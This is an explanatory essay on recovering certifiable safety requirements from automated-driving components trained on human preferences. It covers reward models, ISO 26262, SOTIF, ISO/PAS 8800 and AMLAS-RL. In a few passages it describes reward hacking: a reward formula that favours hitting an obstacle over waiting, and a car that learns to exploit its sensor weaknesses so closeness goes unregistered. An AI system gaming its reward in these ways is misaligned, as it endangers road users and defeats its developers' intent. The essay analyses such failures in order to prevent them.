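# Turning behaviour learned from human preferences into written requirements for safety certification

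## How does a component learn from human judgement, and why is nothing written down?

An automated car has to choose a path many times a second. Engineers can program that choice by hand or have a machine-learning system learn it from examples, including examples of human judgement. People watch two possible manoeuvres and pick the better one, and a training algorithm adjusts the software until it favours the kind they picked. This technique, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous through chatbots such as ChatGPT, and developers of driving systems now use versions of it too.

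Vehicle safety engineering relies on written requirements that someone can read, trace and verify. ISO 26262 calls for them for hazards caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, and ISO 21448 for hazards that arise without any malfunction (the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF). A component tuned on human judgements comes with no such requirements for the behaviour it learned. Before an assessor can approve it under these standards, someone has to recover the requirements. How hard that is depends on what the training process leaves behind.

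### Why engineers ask for verdicts

In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions, usually in simulation, and an algorithm adjusts the software to collect more points. A reward function assigns the points, and developers traditionally write this function by hand.

Attempts to write a reward formula for driving have gone badly. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the terms in researchers' proposed formulas into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. The simplest safety term subtracts a fixed amount for any collision, so a bump at walking pace loses as many points as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Combining the terms creates a worse problem. Suppose the formula subtracts 1 point for every second of delay and 100 points for a collision, and a stationary obstacle blocks the road. Once the wait looks likely to exceed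 100 seconds, driving into the obstacle scores better than waiting. The review describes this failure, though the numbers here are invented. It also found that neither ISO 26262 nor SOTIF contains a definition of safety that a designer could turn into a reward function.

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) notes that designers often have only descriptive guidelines to start from. Somebody has to convert those guidelines into numbers, and asking people to compare answers avoids that step. Lecture slides from UC San Diego explain that people find it difficult to score an answer numerically but are good at telling whether option A is better than option B.

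Human feedback can take forms other than comparison. Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024), in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, distinguish evaluation (ranking or rating what the software did), intervention (taking over the controls) and demonstration (driving well and letting the software copy). They also warn that people giving feedback get tired and distracted, and that nobody can guarantee that each of them drives well.

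### An overtake, judged in pairs

A car travelling at 50 km/h on a two-lane road comes up behind a cyclist riding at 18 km/h, while another car approaches from ahead. A path-selection component receives a set of candidate paths and has to choose one.

The developer tunes this component by simulating overtakes and showing them to raters two at a time. In overtake A, the car slows down, stays behind the cyclist until the oncoming car has gone by, and then passes at 40 km/h with 1.8 metres to spare. In overtake B, it pulls out at once and passes at 50 km/h with 1.1 metres to spare. A rater watches both and clicks on A. The database stores a description of the scene, the two paths, and the rater's choice. Records like this are called preference data. They show which of two behaviours a person judged better, usually without the reason.

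The developer then trains a reward model on many thousands of such records. A reward model is typically a neural network that takes in a scene and a path and puts out a single number, the score $r$. To connect scores with choices, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers A to B equal to the logistic function of the difference in scores:

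$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If the reward model gives overtake A a score of 2.3 and overtake B a score of 1.2, the difference is 1.1. The predicted probability that a rater will choose A is then $1/(1 + e^{-1.1}) \approx 1/1.33$, or about 75%. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give about 95%.

Training works in the opposite direction, from choices to scores. The scores start out more or less arbitrary. For each recorded choice, the algorithm computes the probability that the current scores assign to that choice and takes its negative logarithm as the error. With the scores above, the error is 0.29 if the rater chose A and 1.39 if the rater chose B. The algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers inside it, often millions of them) to reduce the total error. If three raters in four prefer A, the error for this pair is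 smallest when A's score exceeds B's by the natural logarithm of 3, which is about 1.1.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102.3 and 101.2 would fit the choices exactly as well, so a score of 2.3 has no meaning by itself and can't be read as a distance, a probability of harm, or a mark out of ten. The score of a clip is usually the sum of scores for its successive moments, but the rater gave one verdict on the whole clip. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that comparisons constrain only the relative order of clips and do not determine a unique reward for each moment. The record is the same whether the rater disliked the gap to the cyclist, the speed, or the oncoming car. The paper proposes having raters tick reasons from a fixed list along with their choice, and training the network to predict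 those ticks as well.

### From scores to driving

A reward model only scores behaviour. The policy is the part of the system that chooses actions, and there are several ways to obtain a policy from a reward model.

In the textbook version the policy is a second neural network. It drives in a simulator, the reward model scores what it does, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Formally, the algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected sum of future rewards,

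$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $\gamma$, a number a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. After training, the developer can leave the reward model behind. The car carries only the policy.

Alternatively, the scoring network can run in the vehicle. One module proposes paths, the scoring network ranks them, and the car follows the highest-ranked path until the next ranking. The cyclist example works this way. This arrangement is the easiest to assess because the learned criteria are in one identifiable component, and anyone with access can give it a path and read the score.

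A third design, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. For each path, DPO divides the probability that the policy now gives the path by the probability that a frozen copy from before the tuning gives it. The logarithm of that ratio, times a constant $\beta$, replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry formula. If tuning has made overtake A more likely and overtake B less likely, A in effect has a higher score. Engineers can still compute these scores, but they are a by-product of a path generator, which nobody built to hold criteria.

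### What the developer has on file

At the end of this process, the developer of the cyclist component has a database of scenes, paths and choices, one or two files of network weights, the training code, and probably some instructions to the raters.

Those files contain no minimum passing distance, no maximum overtaking speed and no order of priority between dangers. The finished car may leave the cyclist about 1.5 metres, and an engineer can measure that, but no line of code contains the figure and nothing guarantees that the car will keep to it when the cyclist wobbles or the road narrows. When the wide pass would bring the car close to oncoming traffic and the narrow pass would bring it close to the cyclist, the outcome depends on two sums inside a network. The raters settled particular cases of that conflict, but nobody decided on a general rule for which danger should come first.

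People discussing such a component can easily confuse what the raters want, how the reward model scores, how the policy drives, and what someone has written down. Suppose the raters want the cyclist to be safe and not startled. In most of the clips they preferred, the car happened to swing far out, so the reward model gives high scores to large sideways offsets, even in kinds of scene that no rater saw, such as a blind bend. The policy, trained to earn those scores, moves fully into the oncoming lane before the bend. An engineer who has watched a hundred ordinary overtakes has written, "The vehicle shall pass cyclists with a clearance of at least 1.5 metres."

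That sentence is accurate for the hundred overtakes, but the car also follows it in the bend, where doing so is most dangerous. An assessor could check the sentence against the raters' choices, the reward model's scores or the paths the car drives, and the results can differ. Only the last check tests the policy and so gives evidence about how the car behaves, while agreement with the raters is evidence about intentions.

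### Research systems

Most published driving models tuned on preferences are research models. The best documented set of human verdicts comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents 4,021 driving segments of 20 seconds each, chosen for events that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving, such as debris on the road, a cyclist losing control, or a vehicle cutting in. For the critical moment in a segment, a model generated up to 64 possible paths. Software cut these to about a dozen, and trained raters picked three and scored each from 0 to 10.

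In this case, the marking scheme is written down. A path starts with 10 points. The rater deducts 2 for a fault of safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient progress, and may deduct more when several faults coincide. This gives raters more guidance than only asking them which path is better, but it falls well short of a specification for the car. Raters are supposed to mark down near-misses, but the published criteria don't define how close a pass must be to count as one. The scheme also implies a priority that few safety engineers would accept. A path with a single safety fault scores 8, the same as a path with both unnecessary braking and inefficient progress, unless the rater deducts more for the combination.

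A formula called the Rater Feedback Score then uses the verdicts to grade a model's path by how close it is to the three rated paths. A path within a set tolerance of a rated path receives that path's score, and outside the tolerance the score falls exponentially. At speeds of 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h) and above, the sideways tolerance is 1 metre at the three-second check and 1.8 metres at the five-second check. If the raters gave full marks to a path that passed the cyclist with 1.8 metres of clearance, a path with 0.8 metres could earn the same marks at the three-second check. The lowest possible score is 4, so a path that the raters scored 1 and a path that turns right where every rated path turns left both receive a 4.

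These simplifications are reasonable for a benchmark, but they matter more when a model is trained against the formula. Poutine's developers used the Rater Feedback Score as the reward in reinforcement learning, so the model learned to maximise an approximation of the raters' judgement that is imprecise by about a metre. It scored 7.986, the best result among the methods that Xu, Lin and colleagues describe in detail.

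Other researchers have since used a model instead of human raters to choose between paths. In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), most of them also at Waymo, started from a model that predicts 12 possible paths for the car. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that handles images and text, select the best of the 12. Each selection yields 11 pairs, the winner against each of the others, which the researchers used for DPO. Together with ordinary training on the path that human raters liked best, this raised the Rater Feedback Score from 7.29 to 8.16. There are only three human ratings per scene. Pairs taken from these ratings gave a lower score of 8.01 in the same set-up, but brought the predicted paths closer to the raters' favourite, with an average error of 2.67 metres rather than 2.88.

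How well Gemini substitutes for a human rater is less clear than the final score suggests. Before any tuning, the path it picked beat the path model's own most likely path by less than 1% on the Rater Feedback Score, and by about 8% on distance from the raters' favourite. Gemini writes out a chain of reasoning about the scene, the critical objects and the risks before it selects a path, but this training step uses only the selection. Each choice therefore has a written reason, but nothing ensures that the tuned model's behaviour agrees with it.

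*Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and several universities, describes tuning a planner to adopt a driving style, in this case an aggressive one. It gives overtaking a cyclist, rather than following behind, as an example of aggression. The researchers found suitable scenes by looking for moments when a human driver had taken over from the automated system, and they sorted these takeovers into classes such as "too conservative". Their reward is the negative distance between the planned path and the path in the preferred-style data, which is cruder than a reward model. In one scene, the untuned planner stays behind the cyclists or pedestrians ahead, while the tuned one moves into the opposite lane to pass them.

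Distance from the recorded path was a poor measure of whether the tuning had worked, because a pass slightly faster or wider than the recorded one is still a pass but produces a large error. The researchers therefore had five professional annotators compare pairs of paths without knowing which planner had produced them. On average, the annotators judged the tuned planner better than or equal to the untuned one, for the requested style, in 75% of scenes. The researchers had selected these 199 scenes because the untuned planner missed the requested style in them, so the 75% figure does not show how often this would happen on ordinary roads.

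In these records, "better" means "more aggressive, as requested", not safer. *DriveDPO* (2025), a later method that builds safety into the preferences, objects that the Li Auto work aligns style without explicitly considering the safety of the policy. Li and colleagues report a high score on NavSim, a public driving benchmark that penalises collisions, but for a version pretrained without Li Auto's data. For the version tuned towards aggression, they report only distance errors, a diversity measure and the annotators' verdicts. Anyone who extracted a rule about cyclists from this preference data would need to know what the annotators had been asked.

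Papers with "preference" in the title do not always involve people comparing anything. Tian and Goel (2025), in *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models*, derive their preferences automatically from how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded human driving. Vanhoucke's Waymo slides, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, show the effect on simulated vehicles, with "too close to pedestrian" before the tuning and "yield to pedestrian" after it. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines rule-based scores with paths individually labelled as desirable or undesirable, and uses four hand-set weights to balance driving style against safety. Such a system has some of its criteria in readable form and the rest in network weights.

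### Systems on the road

The deployed system closest to the cyclist component is Aurora's software for freight trucks. In *AI Alignment*, an account from inside the company, Bagnell (2024) describes a design in which one part proposes many possible behaviours and another ranks them with a learned reward. The truck follows the top-ranked behaviour, and the process repeats many times per second. The reward comes mainly from expert driving, and training adjusts it until the paths that good human drivers took are the most probable. For situations too rare to have been demonstrated, Aurora's staff label virtual tests. Bagnell places this in the tradition of learning from preferences of A over B, but does not specify how much of the ranking relies on such comparisons.

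Aurora's engineers write some of the truck's rules by hand, such as never leaving the roadway, because they consider it slow, expensive and error-prone to learn what they can simply design in. Bagnell calls these rules invariants. The rest of the truck's driving behaviour is learned and not written down. This is the subtle part of driving, which Bagnell says inflexible rules would make robotic. Aurora's *AI Transparency* states that the company has used its approach to learned behaviour on the road for years. An item from the trade publication FreightWaves, carried by the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI in December 2026, names Aurora among the operators of driverless trucks.

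Waymo's robotaxis, with more than 200 million driverless miles, also learn from a grader. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), reinforcement learning in simulation trains the driving software, with rewards and penalties that depend on a learned evaluator called the Critic. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that the Critic assesses safety, compliance with traffic law, smooth turning and comfortable braking. Rider feedback helps to show where the driving needs work. A separate layer in the car checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Neither account states that people's comparisons train the Critic, so Waymo's fleet is evidence of the commercial use of learned grading, but not of RLHF in the strict sense.

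42HOW's *How Is LI Auto Revolutionizing EV Safety with VLA and AES?* (2025) reports that Li Auto released a driving model in August 2025 that improves through reinforcement learning, but this does not establish that the company's production cars use the style-tuning research.

Tesla describes its driver-assistance system, FSD (Supervised), as learning by imitating human drivers and does not mention comparisons, but the system has the same problem with written rules. Tesla's *Article 39* page, part of the company's case for European approval, says the system chooses its path by continuous probabilistic optimisation, and that this makes it incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations".

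## What must a document contain to count as a safety requirement?

A requirement states what a car's software must achieve, so a neural network with no written rules can satisfy one as well as hand-written code can. But safety standards require somebody to write the requirement down, give the reason for it, and show that the finished software meets it.

For road vehicles, these conditions come mainly from ISO 26262 and SOTIF. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both to AI, though it is less formal than a full ISO standard. These documents shape what engineers and assessors mean by a safety requirement, whatever legal force an approval authority gives them.

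### From a hazard down to the software

ISO 26262 begins with what could go wrong on the road. Suppose a bug in the cyclist component occasionally freezes the cyclist's last known position. The component then chooses a path as if the cyclist were still where she was two seconds ago, and the car pulls back in too early. In the hazard analysis and risk assessment, engineers describe this event and rate its severity, exposure and controllability (*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, 2026). Exposure is how often the car is in such a situation, and controllability is how easily the people involved could still avoid harm.

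The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. The top class on all three ratings gives ASIL D, and one step down on any one gives C. In this example, severity is in the top class because the cyclist could die, and controllability is in the top class because nobody is at the wheel and the cyclist can't see the car coming. If the car overtakes cyclists every week but not on almost every drive, exposure is one step below the top and the event is ASIL C.

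The engineers then write a safety goal that counters the hazard and refine it until it applies to particular pieces of hardware and software. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) sets out the sequence, which for the frozen position might run like this:

- **Safety goal:** The vehicle shall not strike a cyclist because of outdated position data.
- **Functional safety requirement:** The vehicle shall not start an overtake without current position data for the cyclist.
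- **Technical safety requirement:** The tracking computer shall attach a time stamp to every cyclist position that it sends to the planning computer.
- **Software safety requirement:** The path selector shall reject every overtaking path when the newest cyclist position is more than 0.3 seconds old.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) explains that every line inherits ASIL C from the hazard. According to the passage of the standard quoted in *ATRIUM* (2020), functional safety requirements "shall be derived from the safety goals and safe states".

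Software architecture, unit design, and several rounds of verification and testing follow the requirements, according to ISO's summary of Part 6. Engineers draw the process as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and the matching checks up the right. The ASIL determines how rigorous the checks must be. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* marks each method in its tables as highly recommended, recommended or neutral for each ASIL. A developer may use an unlisted method instead, but must explain why it serves the purpose.

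Safety requirements must be traceable in both directions. An assessor should be able to start from a hazard and find a requirement that counters it, software that implements the requirement, and a test with a result. The assessor should also be able to start from any line about time stamps and trace it back to the hazard to the cyclist. Salay and Czarnecki describe the safety case as the document that brings together these links and the arguments that the lists of hazards and requirements are complete enough.

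ISO 26262 doesn't cover everything the cyclist component might do wrong, because its scope excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when it has no fault. The frozen position is a malfunction, so the standard covers it, but a network that runs exactly as trained and leaves the cyclist 0.9 metres of space is performing nominally. Most of what the raters taught the component concerns nominal performance.

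### Hazards without a fault

*Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) describes the SOTIF standard as covering performance limitations and misuse when no faults exist. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know about a scenario and whether it is hazardous.

An overtake on a straight, empty road would be known and safe. Overtaking into low sun, where the cameras misjudge the speed of oncoming cars, becomes known and hazardous once a test driver reports it. The blind bend, where the car swings fully into the oncoming lane, is hazardous but unknown until somebody tries it. The remaining area holds scenarios that nobody has considered but the car would handle safely. SOTIF work consists largely of searching for the unknown hazardous scenarios, then improving the system or restricting its use until the remaining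 risk is acceptable. *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that clause 6.1 requires developers to define "acceptable" by specifying risk acceptance criteria.

The standard attributes these hazards to two kinds of insufficiency. A camera that fails to detect a cyclist in the dark has a performance insufficiency. A system has an insufficiency of specification when it does what its developers specified, but the specification was wrong or incomplete. For ordinary software, an engineer can look for the omission in a document. The cyclist component's training conveyed something like "give cyclists plenty of room" but left out "only where you can see the road ahead", and there is no document in which an engineer could find that omission.

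An extracted description could supply that page. If an engineer obtained it by querying the reward model on thousands of simulated roads, including bends, it might contain the line "moves fully into the oncoming lane, regardless of visibility". The blind bend would then be a known hazard. A description extracted only from the raters' choices would not reveal it, because no rater saw a bend.

### Nine characteristics of a requirement

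Part 8 of ISO 26262 contains a clause on specifying and managing safety requirements, with a section on their attributes and characteristics. ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148:2018, the general standard for requirements engineering, also covers this topic and lists nine characteristics of an individual requirement, which *ImReq* (2026) summarises. The table applies these nine to the sentence an engineer wrote after watching a hundred overtakes: "The vehicle shall pass cyclists with a clearance of at least 1.5 metres."

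| Characteristic | Meaning | The cyclist sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | Has only one interpretation | No. The gap could start at the mirror or the door |
| Singular (or atomic) | Covers one thing | Yes |
| Complete | Needs no further explanation | No. Speeds, road types and visibility are missing |
| Verifiable | Inspection, analysis, demonstration or test can confirm it | Yes, once the measuring points are clear |
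| Appropriate | Imposes no unnecessary design constraints | Yes |
| Conforming | Follows the project's template | Easy to arrange |
| Correct | Reflects the need behind it | Nobody has stated the need |
| Feasible | Achievable within technical, cost and time limits | Unknown on narrow roads |
| Necessary | Removing it would leave a deficiency | Unknown without a hazard |

*ImReq* notes that a reader can judge the first six from the sentence alone, while the last three need information about the project. This matters for extraction because editing, by a person or a language model, can fix the wording of an extracted sentence but cannot establish that 1.5 metres is the right distance.

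A set of requirements must also be consistent and complete. ISO 26262 mandates both, according to *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts* (2024). Requirements are consistent if they don't contradict each other or requirements elsewhere. A requirement to leave 1.5 metres of clearance and another never to cross the centre line will conflict on a narrow road, unless a third requires the car to wait. Completeness is harder to define. Following the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, the paper treats it as relative to something else, such as the results of a hazard analysis. An extracted document might cover everything the component was observed to do and still be badly incomplete in this sense.

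*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that safety requirements should be well-defined, complete and valid, where valid means that meeting them reduces the risk to an acceptable level. For extraction, the most important distinction is between well-defined and valid, since a requirement can be either one without the other. For example, "The vehicle shall pass cyclists with a clearance of at least 0.3 metres, measured from the mirror" is well-defined but not valid, because 0.3 metres is too close to pass a cyclist safely.

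### Why training data cannot stand in for a specification

Machine learning fits this scheme badly. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, found that the left side of the V in the standard's 2011 edition assumes that each component's behaviour is fully specified, so engineers can verify each refinement against the step before. A training set breaks that assumption because it contains only some of the inputs the component will meet. Training doesn't verify the model either. It fits the model to the training data as closely as the model and the algorithm allow, so agreement with those data proves little.

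A high-level requirement for a learned component, such as "identify pedestrians", can still be complete and traceable to a hazard. They argued that some functions below that level may be impossible to specify fully, because nobody can define a pedestrian by rules alone. Rather than conclude that learned components were unfit for cars, they suggested partial specifications, such as a rule that a pedestrian is less than 9 feet tall, which would filter out some false detections.

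This excuse is weaker for choosing a path, because gaps, speeds and sight distances are physical quantities that engineers can limit without first defining a human concept. In an overtake, rules are hardest to write, and the raters' judgements most useful, for trade-offs such as how long the car should hold up traffic to give a nervous rider more room.

Salay and colleagues also assessed the 75 software techniques in Part 6. Of the 34 that cover individual units, about 40% did not apply to a learned component. For example, one technique forbids using the same variable name for several purposes, which helps programmers but is irrelevant to a trained network.

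In their 2018 follow-up, Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 methods and calculated what share remains usable, giving more weight to those the standard recommends more strongly. With no specification but a readable implementation, 50% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remain. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, 26% and 97% remain. A network tuned on preferences has neither a specification nor a readable implementation, so at most 26% of verification methods and 52% of testing methods remain usable. A sound specification would raise the share of usable testing methods from about half to nearly all, but would do little for verification methods such as code inspection, which need a readable implementation. These figures don't measure how much safety each method adds, but they give a fair idea of how much recovering requirements could help, provided that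 the recovered document deserves to be called a specification.

In their 2017 paper, Salay and colleagues also anticipated a problem with learned rewards. A car that loses points for driving too close to others might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it no longer registers how close it is. The researchers thought ISO 26262 could handle such hazards because engineers can trace them to a fault in the reward function.

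They recommended relaxing the demand for a complete specification where a function can't have one, and describing techniques by their purpose rather than by programming detail. Little of this seems to have reached the second edition of ISO 26262 (December 2018), whose list of main changes includes trucks, motorcycles and semiconductors but not machine learning. Related documents covered machine learning instead. ISO 21448 has an annex on its implications, as Simkin notes in *AI and Functional Safety* (2023), and ISO/PAS 8800 followed. Specifying behaviour is still difficult. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), an industry group with members from Airbus, Renault and Continental named "specifiability" as one of seven main challenges, even though it had limited itself to supervised learning, where every training example comes with a correct answer.

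### Stop signs under ISO/PAS 8800

The British standards body BSI has published a worked example of the newer specification. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies it to a neural network that detects stop signs in camera images.

Here too, the requirements start with a safety analysis of the whole vehicle, which determines how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers use that figure, the camera's frame rate and the car's braking distance to work out the requirements for the network. It must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. Another requirement limits false alarms, because a car that brakes for a sign that isn't there may be hit from behind.

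Engineers then translate these requirements into machine learning terms. The network must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false alarms and location errors. It must maintain that score across specified amounts of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage. Hawkins acknowledges that someone has to show that a score of 0.90 guarantees that the three original requirements are met. This step is weak because a good combined score can hide a poor result on one measure.

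The next requirements concern the data. Images must resemble those from the car's own camera, show only signs found on British roads, and cover every feasible combination of the listed conditions. The roughly 52,000 images in the example came from Germany, so the engineers removed signs that don't exist in Britain. They also generated synthetic images because too few showed heavy rain. People not involved in the development then assembled a separate dataset for verification. In those tests, the chosen network maintained its performance of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. If a network meets a requirement under only some of its operating conditions, the developers must report this to the team responsible for the whole vehicle.

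This procedure would have changed how the cyclist component was trained. Hazard analysis would have identified overtaking with a restricted view as a hazard, and the developer would have had to meet a data requirement to show raters examples of overtaking before blind bends.

The specification requires each refined AI safety requirement to trace to a safety requirement from the vehicle team, an assumption or a critical scenario, or to address the root causes of functional insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them. Developers must also justify the requirement as a reasonable way to meet the higher requirement or prevent the insufficiency. The human preferences behind a component are not among these sources. A recorded preference could still serve as evidence for an assumption, but someone would have to justify that use.

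Stop signs are also an easy case, since a sign is either there or not, but a camera image can't show whether a car should have waited three more seconds behind a cyclist. ISO/PAS 8800 offers limited help with such questions. According to *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), the standard has only a few short sections on value alignment (making a system pursue what people actually want), and its current solutions are incomplete for cars that use large language models.

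ISO is already replacing its specification, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which its catalogue lists as due for revision. In March 2026 ISO abandoned a plan for a second part in the same less formal format. The successor is ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* (2026), a full International Standard in several parts. On 7 October 2026 ISO registered Part 1, on definitions, and Part 2, on general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts are to cover particular methods, such as machine learning, in detail. In June ISO also began work on *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026) and on a report (ISO, 2026) about applying the existing specification to automotive use cases.

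The draft third edition of ISO 26262 Part 8, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026), still excludes nominal performance from its scope. It went to a 12-week ballot on 14 October, so a developer seeking approval in December 2026 still works with the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 and the 2024 specification on AI.

### Requirements first, reward function later

AMLAS-RL is the closest existing guide for a component trained on rewards. It extends AMLAS, a University of York method for building machine learning safety cases, to reinforcement learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) divides the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, learning, verification and deployment.

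Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle on wheels that has to reach a destination before its energy runs out, while avoiding an obstacle and spending little time in unsafe zones. It has three safety requirements:

- **SR1:** It reaches the destination with energy left, with a probability of at least 0.6.
- **SR2:** It spends no more than 20 time steps in an unsafe zone.
- **SR3:** It collides with the obstacle with a probability of at most 0.1.

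Each requirement has a reason behind it. The 20-step limit comes from a hazard study that found a substantial risk to the goods beyond that time, and the collision limit exists because staff would be in danger when recovering a damaged vehicle. Even specialists write requirements that fail the test for ambiguity. I corrected the wording of SR3 above because the printed version requires that the vehicle will not hit the obstacle "on any mission with probability of 0.1", which can be read in more than one way. Hawkins, who also co-wrote this paper, uses a similar construction in the BSI example, where the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".

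The reward function appears only in the fourth stage, after the requirements and the test plans. It gives the vehicle points for getting closer to its destination and is meant to deduct 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. Developers may try several reward functions and keep whichever model best meets the requirements. Imrie and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from the reward itself because they expect it to reveal little about the vehicle's overall behaviour.

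This example shows why requirements are so hard to recover from a reward. An engineer who had only this formula could deduce that a collision is penalised as much as 100 steps in an unsafe zone, but could not deduce the 20-step limit, the 60% success rate or the 10% limit on collisions. Even a perfect extraction would give only the relative weight of the two dangers, not the safety requirements.

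In the developers' 1,000 trials, the vehicle reached its destination 60.2% of the time and hit the obstacle in 7.56% of missions. When the verification team then ran 250 trials that started close to the obstacle, the success rate fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose from about 16 steps to 23.48. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle fails SR1 and SR2 in this situation and send the project back to the third stage.

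The evidence is weaker than these verdicts suggest. With 1,000 trials, a result of 60.2% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. The 57.6% result, from only 250 trials, doesn't establish a failure either. For SR2, the tests compare an average with a limit that applies to every mission. An average above 20 proves that some missions broke the limit, but some could also have broken it when the average was 16. The formulas for the automated model checker also swap the codes for collision and arrival, so as printed they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. An assessor who traced the formulas back to SR1 would find the error.

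### Describing and prescribing

In all these procedures, engineers reason from possible harm to a requirement and from the requirement to a component. Extraction starts from the finished component and produces sentences about it. Suppose the cyclist component never leaves less than 0.9 metres. A faithful extraction yields "the vehicle passes cyclists with a clearance of at least 0.9 metres". Changing "passes" to "shall pass" makes the sentence look like a requirement, but a faithful description of unsafe behaviour is not a safety requirement, however precise it is. The component will meet the reworded sentence in every test because the number came from its own behaviour, and the rewording does not make cyclists any safer.

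A requirement extracted from behaviour the system has already learned can still be good if somebody can justify it from a hazard. Part 8 of ISO 26262 has clauses on qualifying existing software components, on arguments from a record of use, and on integrating systems that were not developed under the standard. Imrie and colleagues mention a 2024 safety case by Sivakumar and colleagues that applied three stages of AMLAS to an existing driving component.

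Here is a cyclist requirement in unacceptable form:

> When overtaking a cyclist, the vehicle shall leave a comfortable gap, typically about 1.5 metres, in line with human preferences.

"Comfortable", "typically" and "about" leave a tester with no way to fail the car. The sentence doesn't mention speed, and its only justification is that raters liked what they saw.

An acceptable form could look like this:

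> **PS-12.** When overtaking a cyclist at 30 km/h or more, the path selector shall choose only paths that keep at least 1.5 metres between the outermost point of the vehicle, including mirrors, and the estimated outline of the cyclist and bicycle. This requirement comes from hazard H-7, striking or unbalancing a cyclist during an overtake. Verification consists of simulated overtakes across the operational design domain, including speeds just above and below 30 km/h. Any chosen path with a smaller gap is a failure.

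Both versions specify 1.5 metres, but PS-12 includes a derivation. In this invented example, the engineers allow 0.6 metres for a swerve by the cyclist, 0.2 for errors in estimating her position, 0.2 for the car straying from its path, and 0.5 so that the passing car doesn't unbalance her. An assessor can dispute each of these figures and ask for measurements. If better sensors halve the estimation error, the engineers can reduce the distance to 1.4 metres. Neither is possible when the distance is simply measured from the car's behaviour or from the clips the raters preferred.

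PS-12 is only one requirement in a set. Another has to make the car stay behind the cyclist when no path qualifies, and slower overtakes need their own limit. PS-12 also does not cover the blind bend, where the car may leave the cyclist a generous gap and still meet an oncoming lorry, so that separate hazard needs its own requirement.

Extraction can still contribute a great deal as an input to the hazard analysis. ISO/PAS 8800 allows requirements that trace to the root causes of functional insufficiencies, which developers must first discover. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists insufficiencies found during operation among the specification's recommended inputs for deriving AI safety requirements. Hawkins likewise describes repeated refinement as design, testing and safety analysis reveal new problems.

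In the cyclist example, the hazard analysts would treat the extracted line about moving into the oncoming lane regardless of visibility as a finding. They would record a head-on collision as the hazard and a restricted view as the triggering condition. They would then derive a requirement that the path selector shall not choose a path into the oncoming lane unless the sensors confirm that the lane is clear for the whole distance of the overtake. The existing component would probably fail this requirement. The developer could then retrain the component, add a separate check on its output, or exclude roads with restricted views from the operational design domain.

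The extraction doesn't have to be very accurate when it is used this way. If it reports a dangerous habit that the component doesn't have, the analysts waste an afternoon looking for it in the simulator. The same kind of error in a safety case could convince an assessor that the car has a safeguard that doesn't exist. Omissions are harder to deal with. A description extracted from daylight overtakes contains nothing about rain at night, so the analysts have to look for those hazards themselves.

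## Do human preferences determine a single set of rules?

Human preferences do not determine a single set of rules, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind usually doesn't help. Many reward functions predict the same choices, so two engineers could extract different rules from the cyclist database that both fit every record. Some of these differences are harmless because the car would drive the same way under either rule. Others change how the car drives, but only in situations that no rater judged.

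### What comparisons leave open

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a constant $c$ added to both cancels out:

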